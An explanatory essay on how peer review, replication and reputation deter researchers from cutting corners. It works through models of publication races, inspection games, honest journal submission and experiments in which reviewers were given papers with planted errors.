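# How peer review, replication and reputation hold researchers to quality standards

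## What does it mean to cut corners in research, and why does it pay?

Researchers hold one another to quality standards mainly through peer review, replication and reputation. These checks matter because the person who carried out a study knows far more about its quality than its readers do, and because careless work is often cheaper and quicker to publish than careful work.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) gives a simple example. A structural biologist wants to work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein. She can spend a year growing good crystals, measuring how they scatter X-rays and refining her model, and end with a structure at a resolution of 2.5 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a lower figure means finer detail.) Or she can finish in six months with a structure at 3.0 ångströms. If she thinks another team is after the same protein, the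 six-month version looks attractive. But a researcher who later needs the better structure can't just refine the quick version. He has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch, so the field spends a year and a half on work that one person could have done in a year.

### From carelessness to fraud

Cutting corners means saving effort, or gaining credit, by doing work that is less reliable than its author makes it seem. The biologist above is a borderline case. If she publishes the 3.0 ångström structure and states its resolution, she has hurried but misled nobody. She cuts corners if she skips checks that her readers will assume she made.

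Cutting corners in research ranges from carelessness to fraud. Carelessness includes contaminating a sample, leaving code unchecked or studying too few subjects to settle the question. Questionable research practices are more serious. They stop short of fabrication but make a result look stronger than the evidence is. For example, a researcher may report only the analyses that worked, or come up with a hypothesis after seeing the data and present it as a prediction. Fraud is the most serious and means deliberate fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Much of this range requires no bad intent. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, point out that practices that increase false findings are both common and normal in fields such as psychology, neuroscience and medicine, so a student can learn them from a supervisor as the proper way to work.

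Readers usually cannot tell whether the one significant comparison in a paper was the only one run or the best of twenty. Sometimes the result is absurd enough to reveal the problem. Smaldino and McElreath mention a team that followed the standard methods of its field and found that a dead Atlantic salmon showed neural responses to emotional stimuli. If the subject had been a living person, the same error could have passed for a discovery.

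### Peer review, replication and reputation

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who advise the editor whether to accept it. Acceptance then serves as a public signal of quality for people who lack the time or knowledge to judge the paper themselves. Reviewers normally read the manuscript without watching the research being done, and false positives are notoriously hard for them to spot.

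Replication, broadly, means doing the work again, and researchers distinguish three kinds of check. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives it again, robust if other reasonable analyses of those data give a similar result, and replicable if a new study with new data does. Such checks are rare in many fields. Smaldino and McElreath cite one estimate that researchers replicate less than 1% of the work in psychology.

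A researcher's reputation is what others expect of their future work based on their past work, together with the rewards that depend on that expectation. Peer review and replication get much of their force from reputation. A failed replication or a retraction (a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper) hurts the original paper's author largely because colleagues, employers and funders remember it.

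### Credit and the priority rule

Researchers compete for credit, meaning the recognition, citations, jobs and funding they receive for published work. The priority rule, a long-standing custom of science, gives most of the credit for a finding to whoever publishes it first. The rule encourages people to work hard and disclose what they find, but it also rewards haste. Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Getting scooped, or losing the race to publish first, is common. In a 1974 survey that Hill and Stein cite, nearly two-thirds of scientists had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped in their current work.

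Volume counts as well as speed. Smaldino and McElreath report that newly hired evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Journals also prefer positive results, meaning those that support the hypothesis under test, and many researchers never submit work whose hypothesis failed. Someone who wants a career therefore benefits from producing many positive results quickly, which is possible even if the results are false.

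### How many positive findings are true

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose that researchers in a field test many hypotheses, each either true or false. The base rate, b, is the share that are true. Power, w, is the chance that a study of a true hypothesis gives a positive result. The false-positive rate, a, is the chance that a study of a false hypothesis gives one anyway. The share of positive findings that are true is then:

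wb / (wb + a(1 − b))

The top line counts the true hypotheses that test positive, and the bottom line adds the false ones that also test positive. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with a base rate of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Then 100 are true and 900 are false, and the false ones produce 45 positive results regardless of power. If power is 0.8, the true ones produce 80 positive results, so 80 of the 125 positive results are correct, or 64%. If power is only 0.2, they produce 20, so 20 of 65 are correct, or 31%.

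Power of 0.2 is plausible. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect, the kind most common in social science, was 0.24. This average showed no sign of rising over the period, although Jacob Cohen had warned about low power in a much-cited 1962 paper. Since the reviews drew only on published studies, the figure may be too high.

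A loose false-positive rate does the same harm as low power, because power (w) and the false-positive rate (a) enter the formula only as a ratio. A researcher who keeps power at 0.8 but lets the false-positive rate rise to 0.2 also ends up with 31% of positive findings true. But this helps the researcher's career, because the same 1,000 hypotheses now give 260 publishable results instead of 125. Low power also helps careers because, although each study yields fewer positive results, small studies are cheap and a laboratory can run many of them.

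The formula treats effects as either present or absent, though real effects more often vary in size, and it relies on a base rate that nobody knows for any field. Smaldino and McElreath think the base rate may be as high as 0.1 in some fields and much lower in many others. With a base rate of 0.01, power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, only 14% of positive findings would be true.

### How careless methods can spread without cheating

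Smaldino and McElreath set out to show that poor methods could spread even if no researcher knowingly exploited the system. Their computer model contains 100 honest laboratories, each with a level of power and a level of effort. Effort stands for everything that keeps false positives down, and it takes time. A laboratory with power of 0.8 and effort of 75, on a scale from 1 to 100, has a false-positive rate of 0.05 and begins a new study in 62.5% of rounds. With the same power but effort of 15, its false-positive rate is 0.2 and it begins a study in 76.5% of rounds. When a laboratory tests a new hypothesis, it can publish only a positive result. The low-effort laboratory runs more studies and gets a positive result from a larger share of them, so if one in ten of the hypotheses tested is true, it publishes about two and a half times as many papers.

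After every round, one laboratory closes and a new one replaces it. The program draws ten laboratories at random, picks the one that has built up the most credit, and copies its methods to the new laboratory with small random changes. This represents students of a successful group starting their own groups, or others imitating it. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million rounds. When they held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When they instead fixed effort and let power vary, laboratories came to declare every hypothesis true, a result Smaldino and McElreath call unrealistic.

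They then added replication to the model under favorable conditions. Laboratories could publish every replication, at half the value of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed. Fixing the share of replications at 25% or even 50% of all studies slowed the decline but did not stop it. A simpler version of the model shows why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck, and the highest scorers were among them. Since the model copies the top performers, the average made little difference. How well a penalty deters carelessness therefore depends on how success is rewarded at the top, as well as on how often anyone checks.

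These results depend on the model's assumptions that success is measured by the number of papers, all new findings are worth the same, and negative findings are never published. Smaldino and McElreath concede that in reality many committees try to judge the quality of a candidate's work, and plenty of scientists use rigorous methods and do well. The model is better evidence for the direction of the pressure on researchers where paper counts dominate than for the state of any actual field.

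A more technical objection is to the model's assumption that every laboratory has the same chance of picking a true hypothesis. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let laboratories put effort into choosing hypotheses as well, by developing theory or reading the earlier literature closely. In their main simulation, the chance that a hypothesis is true rises from 0.01 at minimum effort towards 0.25 at the maximum. High effort then becomes stable even without replication, because a laboratory that slackens a little tests more false hypotheses but still works carefully enough to reject most of them, and so publishes less. When every laboratory had a 0.25 chance regardless of effort, however, standards collapsed as in the original model.

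In this version, the low-effort and careful outcomes are both stable, and where a field ends up depends on where it starts. The careful outcome also requires methods that can, with enough effort, bring false positives down to about 8% or less in the main case without replication. Stewart and Plotkin use a single quantity for effort in choosing hypotheses and effort in testing them. A laboratory in their model therefore cannot choose its hypotheses well and then test them sloppily, which seems to be the strategy a clever corner-cutter would prefer. Their objection shows that decline is not inevitable, but it is less reassuring about fields where researchers can have good ideas without testing them carefully.

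### Racing to publish

Hill and Stein, who are economists, start from the opposite assumption about motives: their scientists weigh the options and try to get as much credit as they can. Two of them work in secret on the same project. Each first decides how much to invest in getting it started, which in structural biology largely means the struggle to grow a usable crystal. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to let the project mature, m. Quality, Q(m), rises with time but at a diminishing rate. The project is worth its potential, P, multiplied by its quality, and the winner of the race receives a larger share of that value, θ₁, than the runner-up, θ₂. If π is the chance of winning and r the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards, she chooses m to maximise:

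e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

Waiting improves quality but makes it more likely that the rival publishes first. The scientist will stop sooner if the gap between θ₁ and θ₂ is wide, if a rival has probably entered, or if competing teams tend to start at about the same time. A project's potential multiplies the whole expression, so it affects the best stopping time only through entry. Both scientists invest more in promising projects, which makes a race more likely, so both hurry. The model therefore predicts that work on the most important problems will be the most rushed.

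Testing this requires a measure of quality separate from fame or citations, which few fields have. Structural biology has one in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1971. The archive scores each structure on the quality of the experimental data and how well the proposed model fits them. It calculates or validates the scores itself, so researchers cannot adjust them. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into one index: the resolution, the fit to measurements that the scientist had set aside, and the share of amino acids with implausible angles. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts known beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured maturation as the time from X-ray measurement to deposit, which leaves out the months spent growing crystals. Their sample contained 20,434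 structures, each the first of its protein.

They compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th, leaving aside for now one group of publicly funded laboratories. The high-potential structures were nearly 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base of about 6%. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality also dropped among projects by the same lead researcher, so hasty people choosing fashionable proteins are not the only cause.

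Hill and Stein tested whether high-potential proteins had lower-quality structures because they were harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the molecule shrank the quality effect by only about a tenth. A stronger check used the structural-genomics consortia, which they had previously left aside. The consortia aim to map as many proteins as possible and release the results, and only 19% of their structures appear in a journal article, against 83% of everyone else's. They took slightly longer over high-potential proteins than over others. Using the consortia as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition led other scientists to finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate, because quality fell somewhat with potential in the consortia too, either because the consortia also care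 a little about priority or because important proteins are harder to solve.

However, structures that were in a recorded race were hardly worse than others once the comparison allowed for complexity. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise, because a recorded race is a poor guide to how threatened a scientist felt while working. Hill and Stein also used human origin as a proxy for competition, because human proteins attract more rivals. The effect then returned, with about two months less work and a quality loss of 0.2 standard deviations. This approach assumes that human protein structures differ in quality from others only because of competition, which nobody can fully verify.

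A survey experiment avoids that difficulty, but it asks about imaginary projects. Among 309 structural biologists, those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who expected none. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, a drop of 3.4% on an index of six, with larger drops of 5 to 10% for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. People may not like to admit to skipping checks, so the true effect could be bigger. Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and received 8,237 complete answers from nearly 100,000 invitations. Expected competition shortened the planned time in every field and usually reduced the planned checks. Structural biologists associated importance with competition much more strongly than researchers in other fields did.

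Later deposits of the same proteins close about three-quarters of the gap in quality between the first structures and what Hill and Stein think the consortia would have produced. But the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average and usually requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein derive a cost of $120,000 per structure from a report for the archive, which puts the cost of the repeated work since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. Allowing for a lower or higher cost per structure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The top of the range may be too high, since it counts every repeated structure, whether or not it was better than the one before, while the bottom counts only repeats that brought a full improvement in quality.

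Some of this haste may come from misjudgement. In separate work on priority races, the same two economists found that researchers overestimate both the chance of being scooped and how much they would lose by it. The survey also suggests that they overestimate the chance. Structural biologists put the odds of a rival team at 57% even for a project of middling importance, whereas only about 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories were in a recorded race. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the record includes only races in which both teams deposited a structure. When a team is scooped, it usually still keeps part of the credit. Scientists decide how long to wait based on what they believe about their rivals, so better information about the odds might slow some of them down.

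Structural biologists who had grown crystals of a protein used to announce it, often in print, and by custom other teams then left them to solve the structure without competition. Hill and Stein note that this removed the pressure to rush at the stage where extra time improves quality most. As the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, the custom became too hard to enforce, and structural biologists now tend to keep quiet about what they are working on.

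## Under what conditions does careful work become the best choice?

Careful work becomes the better choice when researchers can expect to lose at least as much as they gain by cutting corners.

### The deterrence condition

Take the structural biologist who is thinking of skipping checks that her readers will assume she made. Let g be what she gains by skipping them. The check probability, p, is the chance that someone examines her work closely enough to find a fault, and s is the chance that such a check reveals it. Exposure costs her L, which covers everything she would lose, from the credit for the paper to later jobs and funding. On average she loses p × s × L by cutting corners, so careful work pays when:

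psL ≥ g

Suppose skipping her own checks saves a researcher one month of work, so the gain g is 1, and exposure would set her back the equivalent of 20 months. If a serious check by others has an even chance of revealing the fault, then p, the probability that a paper receives such a check, must be at least 1/(0.5 × 20) = 0.1, or one paper in ten, for careful work to be her best choice.

Checking more papers can make up for less reliable checks only up to a point. If a check reveals the fault one time in ten, colleagues need to check half of all papers to deter researchers from cutting corners. If a check reveals it one time in 25, the expected loss is only 0.8 even when colleagues check every paper, so cutting corners is still the better choice.

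The condition assumes that careful work always passes a check, but it sometimes fails a replication because of bad luck or a mistake by the replicators. If careful work fails a check with probability f, the condition becomes p(s − f)L ≥ g. In the example, an f of 0.1 raises the required check probability from 0.1 to 0.125. If careful and careless work fail checks equally often, the checks don't deter careless work, however harsh the penalty.

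### When the checker also has a choice

So far the probability of a check has been fixed, but whoever does the checking could spend that time on her own research. Suppose a check takes time worth c to a colleague, who gains b if she exposes a fault and nothing if the work is sound. If a share q of papers has faults, she gains q × s × b on average from a check, and she will do it only if this is at least c.

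Universal care can't last under these rules. If all work were sound, checks would find nothing, colleagues would stop making them, and cutting corners would become safe. If everyone cut corners, colleagues would check everything and careful work would pay again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. It settles at a mixed equilibrium, where some researchers cut corners, colleagues check some papers, and neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. Researchers have no reason to change when p = g/(sL), and checkers have none when:

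q = c/(sb)

If a check takes a month of work and exposing a fault earns credit worth ten months, c is 1 and b is 10. With s at 0.5, the share of bad work is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%. Doubling the penalty L leaves this share unchanged, because colleagues can then check half as often and still keep researchers indifferent between careful and careless work. The table starts from these figures and changes one thing at a time.

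| Change | Papers checked | Papers with faults | Papers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Double the loss from exposure | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Halve the gain from cutting corners | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Halve the cost of a check | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Double the reward for exposing a fault | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Make every check reveal the fault | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

All five changes halve the number of exposed papers, but only those that make checking easier, better rewarded or more accurate also reduce bad work. A fall in scandals is therefore poor evidence that a field has become more careful.

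This result holds even if some researchers gain more than others from cutting corners. Those who gain most do so, and checking adjusts until faults again affect a fifth of papers. But the result depends on colleagues checking more when bad work is common and less when it is rare. Some people check for other reasons, such as relying on the finding for their own experiment. They check at a roughly constant rate, and a heavier penalty then does deter bad work.

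In *Above a Swamp*, Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia (2015) analyse a richer game of this kind. A scientist chooses either high effort, which always produces a reliable paper, or low effort, which does so only some of the time. A colleague then decides whether to verify the result, which can mean repeating the study, testing the claim with another design, or doing follow-up research that would expose a flaw. If the paper is unreliable, verification always reveals this, and the scientist loses the whole value of the publication.

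In the model by Kiri and colleagues, when the cost of a check is low enough to make checking worthwhile, the share of unreliable papers equals that cost divided by the reward for exposing a bad paper. This is the formula above with s equal to 1. When the cost is too high, nobody checks and every scientist chooses low effort. Every equilibrium of the basic model therefore includes some low-quality work. Kiri and colleagues conclude that a field with no exposed errors should cause concern, since the most likely explanation is that nobody is checking.

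In December 2013 Randy Schekman, who had just received the Nobel Prize in medicine, announced that he would stop sending papers to some of the major journals, saying that the pressure for newsworthy findings came at the expense of rigour. In the basic model, making each publication matter less, as many critics of "publish or perish" want, has no effect on quality. A scientist with a less valuable publication has less to lose from exposure, so colleagues must check more often to deter careless work, and the only result is that they find more of the bad papers. Quality improves if the reward for checking goes up at the same time. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule works against this by systematically discouraging replication.

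Kiri et al. then add a reward for the colleague when she confirms a sound result. If this reward outweighs the effort of checking, she checks even when she expects to find nothing wrong, and an equilibrium with no low-quality papers becomes possible. But the scientist will still choose low effort, even when her colleague checks every paper, if the burden of high effort outweighs the loss she expects from certain verification.

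Adding checkers can lower the quality of research. When two colleagues may both verify a paper and would have to share the credit, each checks less, and in the model both the quality of papers and the chance of exposure fall. In small fields, two researchers who expect to judge each other's work for years may each spare the other embarrassment and themselves the effort of checking. Making checks easier can also stop some research from starting, because a scientist who expects scrutiny may drop a project that is worth doing only at low effort, even if the rough result would have been useful to others. Kiri and colleagues suggest that temporary control over one's own data might sometimes be justified for this reason.

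### Checking at a fixed rate

Bad work persists in the inspection game because checkers stop when they find too little. Suppose instead that a funder or journal commits to checking slightly more than 10% of papers, chosen at random, whatever it finds, and announces this in advance. With the figures above, every researcher who responds to the incentives then works carefully. Checking takes an average of about a tenth of a month's work per paper. A heavier penalty now helps, because doubling L halves the number of checks needed.

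A promise of continued checking is hard to keep because a successful programme finds almost no faults and so looks like a waste of money. If the funder cuts it, careless work becomes the best choice again. Checkers must therefore receive the same pay whether or not they find faults.

Journals could provide this kind of commitment through peer review, if reviewers had enough reason to check. In one extension, Kiri and colleagues add a top journal that recognises and publishes only reliable papers. Scientists then choose high effort even without later verification, provided that publishing there is worth sufficiently more than publishing elsewhere. If the difference is too small, certification can do harm, because colleagues stop verifying and scientists may choose low effort where some would otherwise have worked carefully.

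### The value of a good name

Much of what a researcher loses through exposure lies in the future. Suppose that a good name is worth r to her in each period, through invitations, easier funding and the benefit of the doubt. She discounts the future by a factor D, so that a benefit one period from now is worth D times the same benefit today. If exposure ends the benefit for good, she loses Dr + D²r + D³r and so on, which adds up to Dr/(1 − D). Putting this in place of L gives the reputation condition:

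g ≤ D(ps)r/(1 − D)

Suppose a period is a year, a good name is worth one month's work a year, and ps is still 0.05, as in the first example. If D is 0.9, the lost reputation is worth 9 months and the limit on g is 0.45 months, so reputation alone would deter the researcher from a shortcut that saved up to about two weeks. If D is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.05 months, or a day and a half. She would need a D of just over 0.95 to resist the one-month shortcut. The limit is the same whether she considers cutting corners once or in every period.

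D depends on the chance of staying in the field as well as on patience, since a reputation is useful only to someone who stays. If a researcher with a D of 0.9 also has an even chance of leaving research each year, her effective D is 0.45 and her limit falls to about 0.04. An agent that can take a new identity has no reputation to lose. Delayed exposure also weakens the restraint. If exposure comes after five years instead of one, the patient researcher's limit falls from 0.45 to about 0.30.

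These conditions assume that a career is a series of separate choices, each with an average gain and loss. The philosopher Remco Heesen, in *Cumulative advantage and the incentive to commit fraud in science*, gives two reasons why this can mislead. Academics with high status find it easier to gain more, so an early success won through a questionable research practice may help a career overall even if the practice was a bad gamble for that paper. Careers also have bottlenecks. If ten people compete for one permanent post and only the most impressive record wins, a gamble that lowers someone's average result may still raise her chance of coming first. Questionable practices can then spread among those who win posts, even though the practices bring no benefit on average. Similarly, in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless laboratories that escaped detection outscored careful ones.

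### How costs can make submission honest

There are possible deterrents besides exposure after publication. Authors know more than journals about how good their papers are, and they choose where to send them. In *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021) ask when authors would send only their good papers to high-ranking journals. They draw on signalling theory, which biologists and economists use to explain how communication can stay honest when the parties' interests conflict.

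In one model, a high-ranking journal accepts good papers more often than weak ones, and a low-ranking journal accepts every paper. Suppose a paper is worth 12 to its author in the high-ranking journal and 4 in the low-ranking one, and the high-ranking journal accepts half of the good papers and a fifth of the weak ones. If submission is free, the author should submit every paper to the high-ranking journal first, because a rejected paper can still go to the low-ranking one. Doing so raises the expected value of a good paper by 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 4 and that of a weak paper by 0.2 × (12 − 4) = 1.6.

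Now suppose that each submission to the high-ranking journal costs the author 2, whether as a fee or as time spent on formatting and waiting. A good paper is still worth sending, and a weak one no longer is. Any cost between 1.6 and 4 has this effect. In general, if V is the extra value of the high-ranking journal, C the cost of submission, and Pₕ and Pₗ the chances that the journal accepts a good and a weak paper, submission is honest when:

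PₕV > C > PₗV

The better reviewers can tell strong papers from weak ones, the wider the range of submission costs that deter only the weak ones. If reviewers can't tell them apart, no such cost exists. The cost also needs to rise with the extra value of publishing in a high-ranking journal. If that value doubled from 8 to 16, a cost of 2 would no longer keep weak papers away. Tiokhin and colleagues therefore warn that faster decisions and simpler formatting, which authors generally welcome, may bring high-ranking journals more weak papers.

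Tiokhin and colleagues study honest submission rather than careful research, and they take the quality of papers as given. If an author can choose the quality, the flat charge slightly weakens her reason to do good work. With free submission, a good paper is worth 8 to her on average and a weak one 5.6, a difference of 2.4. With the charge of 2, the good paper is worth 6 and the weak one, which now goes straight to the low-ranking journal, is worth 4. The difference shrinks to 2 because only good papers incur the charge.

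A penalty for resubmitting a rejected paper works better. Tiokhin and colleagues show that it can keep submission honest even when the first attempt carries no penalty, because journals reject weak papers more often. With a resubmission penalty of 2.5, the weak paper still goes to the low-ranking journal and is worth 4, but the good one is worth 6.75. If careful work takes an extra 2.5, an author would do it under this rule but not under either of the others. The penalty need not be money. If journals published their reviews of rejected papers, editors at the next journal could see a weak paper's bad reviews. Tiokhin and colleagues note that this might also expose unpublished ideas to rivals, or lead later reviewers to simply follow earlier ones.

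Limiting how many times a paper can be submitted can also keep authors honest. If each paper could go to only one journal, the author in the example would choose between a certain payoff of 4 and a gamble worth an average of 6 for a good paper or 2.4 for a weak one, so she would gamble only on good papers. But half of her good papers would then appear in no journal.

Fees and delays also affect some researchers more than others. A large laboratory can easily pay a fee and give the formatting to junior staff, so a fee that stops a lone researcher may not stop a rich group from submitting a weak paper. Reputation could replace some of these fees and delays where journals deal with the same authors repeatedly. Editors who share what they know about authors can detect patterns that none of them would notice alone, but they must know who wrote each paper, which may bias their decisions.

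### Why ordinary credit-seeking can produce unreliable work

All these conditions assume that researchers weigh gains against losses. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, argues that researchers who do this to gain credit will predictably publish too early, even if nobody commits fraud and journals don't favor positive results.

Heesen's scientist decides how sure she wants to be of a result before publishing it. Let x be the probability that the result will hold up, meaning that either nobody tries to repeat it or later studies on balance support it. A higher x takes more time, and certainty would take forever. She chooses x to get as much credit as possible per unit of time, which is:

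(studies finished per unit of time) × [x × (chance that a journal accepts a sound result) × (credit for it) + (1 − x) × (chance that a journal accepts an unsound result) × (credit for it)]

The benefit to society has the same form, with social value in place of credit. Heesen assumes that credit matches social value for sound results but exceeds it for unsound ones, because those waste other people's time and may do harm. If reviewers let some unsound results through, the x that is best for the scientist is then lower than the x that is best for society, except in special cases where the two are equal.

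Heesen illustrates the loss of speed with the function 1 − x², where x is the probability that a result is sound. Suppose also that journals accept 60% of sound results and 30% of unsound ones, and that an unsound result earns half the credit of a sound one. The scientist then earns the most credit by publishing when x reaches 0.48. The best x for society is 0.58 if unsound results have no social value, and 0.70 if an unsound result does as much harm as a sound one does good. In the second case, the scientist finishes about 50% more studies than she should. Society's best x is below 1 in every case, because a field that never risked an error would publish almost nothing.

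The gap would close if reviewers never accepted an unsound result, but Heesen thinks that is too much to ask. Stricter editors would also reject more sound work. Abolishing peer review would not help either, since people would still have to decide quickly what to read and cite. A cap on the number of papers per scientist would have to suit people who work at very different speeds. The most direct remedy is to reduce the credit for results that fail, for instance by making hiring committees aware of them. This would raise L in the deterrence condition, though Heesen doubts that the information would spread widely enough.

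*What do we learn from formal models of bad science* argues that the results of models like Heesen's are built into the set-up and are not robust, and that incentives explain only part of the low replicability of some sciences. The criticism that the results are built in is partly fair to Heesen's model. Once unsound results can pass review and earn more credit than they are worth, it takes little further argument to show that scientists will hurry. The model is still useful for showing how little one has to assume to reach that conclusion, and some of its assumptions have independent support. Heesen cites studies which found that researchers kept citing papers after later work had contradicted them, and even after retraction. Hill and Stein's data on actual protein structures also provide evidence that competition speeds up work and lowers its quality. None of this establishes how much of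 the replication problem is due to incentives.

Another reply is that scientists care about more than credit. Heesen answers that scientists who hurry are more likely to succeed, so hurrying should spread regardless of what individuals want. He thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if other motives exactly offset the incentive to hurry, but admits he cannot rule it out.

### Would a love of truth do better?

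Bright (2016) argues in *On Fraud* that scientists who care about the truth rather than credit may have reasons of their own to commit fraud. In his model, several scholars study the same question, and each privately obtains a result. Each then announces an answer, honestly or not, and the field adopts an answer based on how many scholars support it. A credit-seeker wants the field to adopt the answer she announced, while a truth-seeker wants it to adopt the true answer, whoever proposed it.

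Suppose three economists ask whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment. The third one's data point to "no", but she distrusts the data and believes the answer is "yes". She expects her two colleagues to disagree with each other, so her announcement will decide the matter. If she is a truth-seeker, she will report "yes" and misrepresent her data, which Bright calls a noble lie. If she is a credit-seeker, she will be on the winning side whatever she announces, so even a small risk of punishment is enough to keep her honest.

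If both colleagues are going to say "yes", a credit-seeker with data for "no" will misreport it to join the majority. A truth-seeker has no reason to do so, since she can't change the outcome. But her honesty in this case makes little difference to what the field believes, whereas the noble lie changes the result. Bright therefore worries most about eminent scientists, who have the most influence on what others believe. In his model, wanting both truth and credit creates more occasions for fraud than wanting truth alone.

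Truth-seekers in the model stay honest if they trust their own results completely. Bright doubts that this is a good ideal, because such people would ignore strong evidence from everyone else. As a historical parallel, he mentions the makers of scientific atlases who drew an idealised plant or crystal instead of the specimen in front of them, so that readers would not mistake the specimen's peculiarities for typical features. They could do this openly because their colleagues at the time considered it good practice.

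Their openness also points to a weakness in Bright's model, where scholars can announce only an answer. A real researcher who distrusts her data can publish them and explain why she thinks they mislead, which serves the truth better than a lie. She may still be tempted to lie for the sake of the truth if she expects readers to remember the result and ignore the warning. Nobody knows how often this happens, and Bright notes that such fraud is hard to tell apart from fraud for the sake of a career. His argument does show that changing researchers' motives need not reduce what they gain from fraud. A truth-seeker may see saving her field from a mistake as a gain, so a penalty large enough to deter a careerist may be too small to deter her.

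### Can incentives explain trust?

Scientists rely on each other's honesty most of the time. Desmond, in *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust*, calls this default trust. Scientists believe a competent colleague's claim unless it conflicts with something they already believe, and even if they disagree, they don't suspect her of trying to deceive them. Peer reviewers look mainly for honest errors, and collaborators use each other's analyses without redoing them. Desmond argues that credit incentives cannot justify this trust, however well a field rewards replication.

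Desmond extends Heesen's model by letting the scientist choose what kind of claim to make. Others may replicate the claim, fail to replicate it, get an unclear answer, or never try. A successful replication brings the most credit and a failed one the least. A scientist who is unsure of a claim can therefore make it too minor to attract a replication, or so hard to test that a replication would settle nothing. In the deterrence condition, a minor claim has a low p and a claim that is hard to test has a low s. If L is 20, g is 1, half the field's replicators would test a claim, and a test would reveal its fault only one time in 20, the expected loss is 0.5. That is less than g, so it deters nobody. Colleagues who know this need a claim to be both important and easy to test before they can infer that its author believes it. Desmond calls the result qualified trust.

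In *Science as a moral system*, Blancke (2022) argues that people habitually judge both what others tell them and who is telling it. Speakers know this, so they protect their reputations by being accurate and giving reasons. Because a reputation belongs to a person and not to a single paper, a careless minor claim can lead others to doubt its author's major ones. This gives researchers a reason to be careful even with claims that others are unlikely to replicate. But it works only if somebody occasionally checks the minor claims, or if the author can't tell in advance which ones will be checked, because her reputation can't reflect the quality of claims that nobody ever checks.

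Desmond argues only that policy should not rely on incentives alone, and he does not oppose rewards for replication. The inspection game gives this view some support. Suppose that nine researchers in ten would never cut corners, whatever the reward. At most 10% of papers then have faults, and with the earlier figures a check earns at most 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, half of what would make checking worthwhile. Nobody checks, so the remaining tenth cut corners without being caught. Colleagues who trust every paper are still right nine times in ten, which is better than the 80% that checking achieves when everyone responds only to incentives. However, their trust depends entirely on the honesty of the majority, and without checks they would be slow to notice if that majority shrank.

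## What does peer review catch, and what does it miss?

Almost every paper in a journal or at a major conference has gone through peer review, so the probability of being reviewed is close to 1. Whether review deters researchers from cutting corners therefore depends on how often reviewers notice a fault and how serious the consequences are for the author when they do.

### From submission to decision

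*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviewed its 9,122 submissions in 2021. Authors removed their names and submitted by late May. Area chairs, who each oversaw a batch of papers, suggested reviewers, and by early August nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Authors had a week to reply. The reviewers then discussed the paper, and its area chair recommended a decision. More senior chairs compared standards across area chairs and helped settle borderline cases. The conference accepted 25.6% of the papers and told authors the outcome in late September. Journals work similarly, but an editor runs the process and can ask for a revised version before deciding.

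Reviewers judge a paper from its text. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published statistics, points out that reviewers seldom have the data or code and probably wouldn't have time to check the analysis if they did. They also don't usually see analyses that the author ran but left out. They may carefully check only part of the text itself. On the NeurIPS form, a confidence rating of 3 out of 5 means that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

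### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure what reviewers notice is to give them a paper with known errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who sent a report, 16% found none of the errors. The median reviewer found two, and nobody found more than five.

A larger trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, recruited 607 BMJ reviewers and gave them three published reports of randomised trials, one after another, each altered to contain nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each report, and they found an average of 2.58 to about 3 of the major errors.

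Some of these reviewers had received training between papers. At first, the trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than the control group. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in the life sciences, notes that this advantage had disappeared when the researchers tested them again six months later. Training did not change how long reviewers spent on a paper, but it made them more likely to recommend rejection.

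In another experiment, described in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a fictitious paper's results did not support its conclusions. This failure is more worrying than the others because a reader can compare a paper's conclusions with its results without needing the data or code.

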